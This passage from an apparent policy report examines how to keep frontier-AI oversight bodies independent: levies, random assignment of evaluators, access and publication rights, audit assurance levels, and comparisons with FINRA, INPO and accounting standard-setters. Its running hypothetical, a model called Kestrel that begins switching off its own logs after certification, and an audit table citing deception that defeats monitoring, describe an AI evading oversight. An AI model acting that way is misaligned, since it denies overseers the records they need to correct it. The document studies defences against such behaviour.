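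The second question is national security, which has no real precedent at FINRA. Examining a broker has never produced information that was itself a national security asset, but testing a frontier model might reveal a new way to attack a power grid. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. It could become an extension of the intelligence agencies, without their legal protections, if it worked too closely with them, but with too little contact, dangerous abilities could go unexamined and an adversary might discover them first. A private authority might find this particularly difficult because its testers would need classified knowledge to recognise some dangers, and only the government can provide it.

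The article also raised doubts about whether such a body would have enough legitimacy. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to accept standards from an American body funded by industry, and presumably even more so if no government supervised it. That reluctance would be a serious obstacle to the authority becoming the international institution that governments called for in September. The American public might not trust it either if it measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

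The authority looks most promising on the fourth question, access and talent. The founders could write permanent access into the membership contract, instead of granting it release by release, and lend their own engineers as inspectors, as nuclear utilities do through INPO. A public body might need years and a new law to get the same access and staff. But the engineers would know they were going back to one of the companies they were judging, and members could renegotiate the contract after a bad result.

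The fifth, measurement, would be difficult for any overseer. Models quickly reach top scores on benchmarks, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate goes out of date when a company changes the model. Kestrel might pass in March, receive an update in April and start switching off its logs in May. FINRA deals with change by examining firms repeatedly, and an AI authority would have to retest models, perhaps after every significant update. The article's solution begins with funding standards separately from testing.

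### Standards from a board that no president controls

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, defends private standards for a different reason. He argues that since the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. An AI regulator would too, so a president could tell it to approve a friendly company's model or block a critic's.

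This also weakens the comparison with FINRA. Its supervisor, the SEC, used to have some protection from the White House, but on Gadinis's reading it no longer does. A supervised AI authority would therefore face a risk of White House influence through its supervisor that the NASD's reformers had less reason to consider in 1996.

Gadinis thinks companies already have many of the procedures they need. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He argues that companies lack an independent person to check that they followed their procedures. California has begun to register such inspectors, but they have no common written standard to inspect against.

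His model is the body that sets international accounting standards. Professional bodies set it up as a committee in London in 1973 and ran it themselves for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise its standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 it became a board whose full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 securities regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

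This is a better model for an international body than FINRA, because it spread across borders without a treaty and no single government runs it. But it supports the case against a company-run authority more than the case for one. By Gadinis's own account, the accountants' club became independent only after a public regulator with something to offer refused to accept it. For the AI authority to become independent, someone with similar power would have to refuse to recognise it until its founders gave up control.

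The board has also faced political pressure. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, it hurriedly relaxed a rule on how banks value their assets after the European Union demanded it. Good accounting standards also did not make auditors honest. Companies choose and pay their auditors, and after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress moved the policing of American auditors from the profession to a new board under the SEC. Gadinis's plan needs both an independent standard and some protection for the people who check compliance with it.

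### What Congress might put in its place

The three serious bills in Congress would each restore a public supervisor. Hashim and colleagues consider the MONITOR Act a full licensing system, because a developer would need approval before each release. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. They judge the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, to be the strongest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties and let the government limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities.

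None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so California's rules would stay in force. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a vote, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

Congress could also turn the companies' authority into something closer to FINRA. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations for testing, and the authority plans to certify outside auditors. A law could recognise those auditors, require every frontier developer to use them, and let a public agency reject the authority's rules. This would add the mandate, compulsory membership and supervisor that the plan lacks.

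Which body opens first would affect how much control the companies keep. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would take effect only 18 months later. If the authority opens in early 2027 and Congress passes the bill that summer, the companies' standards will have been in use for nearly two years before most of the public rules apply. By then auditors will have trained on the companies' standards and customers may have written them into contracts, so it would be easier for the new regulator to adopt their definition of a safe model than to write its own.

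## Which rules keep an oversight body independent?

A public supervisor needs more than a law that creates it to stay independent. It also needs rules on who funds it, who picks its evaluators, what they may see and publish, and who can overrule them. Most of these rules guard against capture. Absorption and replacement are harder to prevent, because a government can always sell an overseer or accept a company-run one in its place.

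### Money and the choice of evaluator

A levy protects an overseer if companies owe the same amount whatever it finds. ITSO had to negotiate its funding with Intelsat, and Intelsat cut it. Under a compulsory levy, the developer of the hypothetical Kestrel would have to pay even if it was furious about a test result. Illinois has moved in this direction. From January 2028, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will make developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue help pay for running the scheme, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

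A company should owe the levy no matter which overseer it deals with. Otherwise overseers may compete for fees by being lax, as the Office of Thrift Supervision seemed to do. Taxpayer funding removes the financial link with companies, but a hostile government can cut that funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also considers having insurers pay, since they lose money if an auditor misses a danger. It finds little evidence on how well any of these alternatives works and calls for research before anyone chooses one.

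If the body assigns the evaluators, companies can't pick lenient ones. This rule has some of the best evidence, since it was part of a set of reforms that made pollution auditors in Gujarat report more honestly. But it requires enough evaluators to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. They add that many experts in the field own shares in the companies.

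The Illinois act requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, but the developer chooses which one, an arrangement that Gujarat's reform removed. The auditors must meet rules on conflicts of interest. DLA Piper (2026) describes the act as the only American AI law that requires outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the act.

### What evaluators may see and publish

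A legal right to model access takes away a company's easiest threat, which is to stop cooperating. Illinois auditors may see all the materials they reasonably need. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Counting hours of testing can hide how little the testers saw. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a weighted total,

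T = Σ h × i × a,

where h is the number of hours a tester worked, i is the tester's independence and a is the depth of access. Full access counts as 1 and the public interface as 0.2. A fully independent team that spends 1,000 hours on Kestrel's public interface earns 200 weighted hours. With full access it would earn 1,000. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, but even rough ones would make it harder for a company to advertise a long test that could never have found the logging fault.

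Deep access creates a security risk, because each person who can examine a model is another possible target for spies. At least two frontier companies have already had research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. Evaluators may therefore have to work on company premises or on monitored computers, which slows them down and puts them among the people they are judging.

A right to publish stops a company from suppressing an evaluator's findings. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that evaluators should keep trade secrets and national security information confidential but otherwise be generally free to publish, even about a developer's conduct during the review. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the proposal at length. The offer is generous for a company under review, but the exception for proprietary details might still cover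 much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment.

In Illinois, the developer will have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report, and must give the full report to two state authorities. Officials who have the full text can check whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding. But INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, fears that publication may make staff less frank.

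### Boards, careers and supervision

A board majority without industry ties prevents companies from outvoting the public, and could also stop them from voting to sell the body or close it down. The NASD adopted such a majority after the odd-eighths scandal, but it made other reforms too, so it is unclear how much the board contributed. Checking every member's investments and clients each year would help keep the majority free of industry ties, though the body would lose some knowledgeable people.

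Limits on when auditors can work for the companies they audit make it harder for a company to reward them with a future job. An early version of California's law on AI auditors would have barred them from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The version that became law in September 2026 only bans conflicting interests in general and forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company during the audit (CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor could apparently start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends. The case for a longer ban rests mostly on theories such as Laffont and Tirole's.

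The other rules have force when a public authority can step in, as the SEC can with FINRA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can with INPO. The authority can also refuse to recognise a company-run body as a replacement. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval and which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would protect the public only while the government wanted strict audits.

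Periodic outside review is the best defence against changes too gradual to notice from year to year. Such reviews by national auditors found weaknesses at the American nuclear regulator and in Gujarat. For AI, reviewers could give two teams the same evidence on Kestrel and see whether the teams reach the same conclusion. The reviewers would need to read confidential files. A fixed timetable would also help, because a body in trouble is unlikely to invite a review.

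### A seat for public-interest groups

In *Tripartism* (1991), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that some common protections against capture also damage useful cooperation. Suppose Kestrel's developer can voluntarily report a minor fault, at a cost of $3 million, and that doing so earns the inspector's trust, which saves the company $2 million a year in extra tests. If the same inspector stays for four years, reporting saves the company $8 million, more than it costs. If the body rotates inspectors every year, reporting saves only $2 million, so the company has reason to keep quiet. But a four-year posting also gives a corrupt inspector time to exchange favours with the company.

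They proposed letting the relationship last and having a third party watch it. A public-interest group would receive all the regulator's information, take part in negotiations and have the same right to sue as the regulator. In Kestrel's case, the group would read the full test report, attend the meeting about repairs and go to court if the body ignored the fault. The developer would then have to win over both the group and the inspector. Groups would compete for the role, so another could replace one that became too friendly.

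Ayres and Braithwaite also concluded that some forms of capture are desirable. If an inspector overlooks late paperwork and the company repairs a dangerous fault early in return, the public may be better off than under strict enforcement.

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimated how many subtle ways interest groups can exert influence. A group with a seat might use it to raise money or win publicity. In AI, where a few donors support many of the organisations, competing groups may be less independent of each other than they look. A campaign group could hardly be given every detail of how a model can attack power grids.

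An official advocate could reduce the secrecy problem. From the 1970s, many American states appointed public advocates to represent customers when utilities asked to raise prices. An AI advocate could employ people with security clearances and have a duty to challenge the body's decisions. But the advocate would depend on government funding, so it would protect better against companies than against the state.

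### Different funders for different jobs

The Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator proposes that separate organisations, with separate finances, handle safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation. Only neutral sources outside the industry would fund the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which already runs common AI benchmarks.

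For Kestrel, a publicly funded group might set a limit of one logging failure per 1,000 runs. Companies would pay for a simulated office where any evaluator could test models on long assignments. A separate evaluator would run the tests and report 3 failures. The developer would have helped pay for the office without influencing the limit or the failure count.

This would put industry money where it does the least harm, but the testing tools can also bias results. If the simulated office offered only ten-minute tasks, and Kestrel's logging failed only after several hours, every evaluator would miss the failure. The people who write the specifications would therefore need to approve the tools too. The plan also needs enough neutral funding, which governments would probably have to provide.

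### Licensed private verifiers

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government would set the results it wants and license several private regulators. Each AI company would have to buy regulatory services from one of them, and the government would check that the regulators achieved those results.

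Competition could produce better testing methods faster than a ministry would. The idea also suits a world without a treaty, since one private regulator could hold licences in many countries and adapt its work to each one's requirements. In their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark accepted that the model would not always work.

Companies would still choose their regulator, as banks chose rating agencies. Clark and Hadfield respond that private regulators would not compete on how well they achieve public goals, because the government would hold them all to the same results. That requires results the government can measure, so a regulatory market is better suited to frequent, countable harms than to rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 2% chance. After five years,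 the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 90% chance. The government could hardly tell from these records which regulator was lax, so it would have to repeat the regulators' tests.

In 2025, California's bill offered civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later version only presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could try to disprove this. Either reward would have made a lenient certificate very valuable. The law that passed in September 2026 contains neither, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. It gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", which will report annually to the agency and the legislature.

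Virginia has been more cautious. One version of its bill would have required verifiers to get a state licence (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), but the law the governor signed in April only orders a study, according to Fathom (2026), a group that promotes the model. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would go further by requiring large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year and give it unredacted records. The federal centre could suspend verifiers or refer cases to the attorney general, but developers would still choose which licensed verifier to hire.

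### How much can an audit promise?

Two evaluators may both declare Kestrel safe even though one spent three weeks with the public interface and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage, who founded the auditing non-profit AVERI, and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show this difference. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
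|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Model versions through an interface, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper system access, extensive records, staff interviews | Faults outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and company activities | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
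| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet technically feasible. METR's November assessment of Anthropic had some features of level 2 but was not an audit of the whole company. Level 4 is meant for cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

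The levels also set stricter independence rules for deeper audits. Auditors would face waiting periods between jobs from level 2, and someone other than the audited company would have to pay them from level 3. But outside payment may matter most at level 1, where a lenient auditor would be hardest to catch because auditors take most of what a company tells them at face value.

Some of the proposal's more than forty authors work for organisations that could win business from compulsory audits. AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The levels would be useful despite these interests, because a company could no longer present a short test as a full inspection.

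### The costs of keeping companies out

An overseer that never talks to developers would soon be running outdated tests. *Making Good Financial Regulation*, a book on capture written after the 2008 crisis, accepts that rule-makers need information from industry, which makes some influence inevitable. Reiss (2012) goes further and argues that a close relationship can serve the public, for example when companies warn regulators about unintended consequences. Reiss treats the effect of each relationship as an empirical question. METR's record at Anthropic supports this view, since access made METR's criticism better informed.

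Mehta suggests a workable compromise in which company engineers rotate through expert groups but step aside when their employer's case comes up. An engineer from a rival company could explain, without voting on Kestrel, why logging fails on long tasks. Stepping aside is less effective when all the companies want the same lenient rule, so engineers should probably advise on standards and let others decide.

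Strict career rules may also drive away the people the body needs. Few good engineers will take a lower salary if they must then spend a year out of work. The body could pay them for that year. If 8 of its 40 testers left for developers each year and each received $200,000, this would cost $1.6 million a year. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that recent company employees work only as specialists on narrow tasks and not lead audits.

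Some findings must remain secret because they would help attackers, but the body could still publish the model's name, the level of assurance, the overall conclusion and the number of findings withheld. An arbitrator with clearance to see the withheld findings could settle disputes over redactions. Readers would then have to trust the arbitrator rather than the company that requested the redactions.

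### When one government holds the controls

Excluding companies from an oversight body can leave it under the control of a single government. A president who controls the only body able to block a model could punish a critic's company, protect a friend's, or keep a dangerous capability for the army. The American testing centre has already moved closer to the White House.

California faced the same problem on a smaller scale. One version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission and let the governor appoint five members. The advocacy group Encode objected that no single branch of government should have that much influence, and a committee agreed to give each house of the legislature one appointment. The final law dropped the commission and gave the work to an agency that answers to the governor.

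Mehta's alternative is the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from many countries agree on standards that each applies at home. No single government writes the rules, and none has to let foreign inspectors into its banks. But a national supervisor can apply the common standards weakly. Mehta also points out that even mature financial rules change with politics. The United States tightened its process for designating systemically important financial firms in 2023, then proposed reversing part of that change in 2026.

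The network of evaluators that Komaitis proposes would spread knowledge more effectively than power. If the American government suppressed a finding about Kestrel, an institute in Nairobi or London with access to the model could publish its own, but it could not stop a release in the United States.

### The rules applied to five bodies

| Rule | Institute network | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority | FINRA | INPO |
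|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy or public money | Public money | No, members' fees | Not announced | Yes, fees from compulsory members | Dues that are hard to avoid |
| Body assigns evaluators | Institutes send their own, if the company agrees | Does not inspect members | Not announced | Yes, its own examiners | Yes, often members' staff |
| Legal right of access | Only the EU's AI Office | No | No | Yes, as a condition of membership | No, but refusal endangers insurance |
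| Right to publish | Varies by country | General guidance only | Not announced | Publishes penalties | No, reports are confidential |
| Board majority without industry ties | Governments are in charge | No | Not announced | Yes | No |
| Limits on moving to companies | Varies by country | None published | Not announced | Limited | No, it borrows members' staff |
| Public authority can step in | Each government, for its own institute | No | No | Yes, the SEC | The NRC can act against plants |
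| Periodic outside review | No joint review | None published | Not announced | Yes, by the SEC | No regular public review |

FINRA satisfies most of the rules but still missed Madoff's fraud. INPO breaks several of them and has probably made nuclear plants safer, but its members have strong reasons to want each other inspected. AI developers have much weaker reasons to want that, so independence rules matter more for them.

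The institute network does best on funding and governance but has little power to demand access. The planned Standards Authority could have excellent access but be controlled by companies. The presence or absence of these rules in its charter will be better evidence of its founders' intentions than its name or chief executive.

### Funding and staffing a multinational body

A joint body could begin with countries that pass matching laws, without waiting for a treaty. Each country would let developers sell frontier models only if they paid a levy and gave the body's evaluators access. If eight developers together sold $80 billion of AI services a year in those countries, a levy of 0.05% would raise $40 million, four times the American testing centre's budget.

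| Yearly expense | Cost |
|---|---|
| One level 2 audit of each developer, at $1.5 million | $12 million |
| Two level 1 audits of each developer, at $500,000 | $8 million |
| Repeat tests | $4 million |
| Standards, secure facilities and administration | $16 million |
| Total | $40 million |

Companies should pay the levy into a common fund, because a government that collected the money first could hold it back. The laws should also fix the rate for several years and require the body to build up a reserve. ITSO's reserve ran out during its dispute with Intelsat. If a country that provided a quarter of the income withdrew, the body would lose $10 million a year. A $40 million reserve would let it keep all its staff for four years while it adjusted.

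Governments would nominate the board, but the rules could limit each nationality to two members, as the UN's scientific panel does. People with current ties to developers could advise the board but not vote. The members' regulators could veto an appointment but not a decision about a model. Securities regulators have a similar veto over appointments at the international accounting board. The board would choose a director for a single six-year term, so no government or company could offer reappointment as a reward.

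The board would accredit evaluation organisations and draw two at random for each audit. Suppose there are 12, and Kestrel's developer is friendly with 3 of them. If the developer could choose, it would always get a friendly evaluator. If the board drew one at random, the developer would get a friendly evaluator 25% of the time. If the board drew two, both would be friendly about 4.5% of the time (3/12 × 2/11).

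Nationality complicates the random draw of evaluators. Those from the developer's own country may be the only ones allowed to see classified material, but they may also want to protect a national champion. The body could draw one evaluator from the home country and one from abroad. If 6 of the 12 candidates come from the home country, and 2 of those and 1 of the foreign ones are friendly to the developer, the chance of drawing a friendly pair is 2/6 × 1/6, or about 5.6%. That is slightly higher than the 4.5% chance when both are drawn from the full pool. Both evaluators would need the same access and the right to publish separately if they disagreed.

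The law might not let foreign evaluators inspect a developer's model. Brundage and colleagues note that China restricts transfers of important data abroad, and that American export controls and investment reviews can keep AI technology from certain foreigners. Foreign evaluators might therefore have to work inside the developer's country, on equipment its government had approved. If that government still refused them entry, the oversight body could not inspect the model, and the other member countries would have to decide whether to keep the model off their markets.
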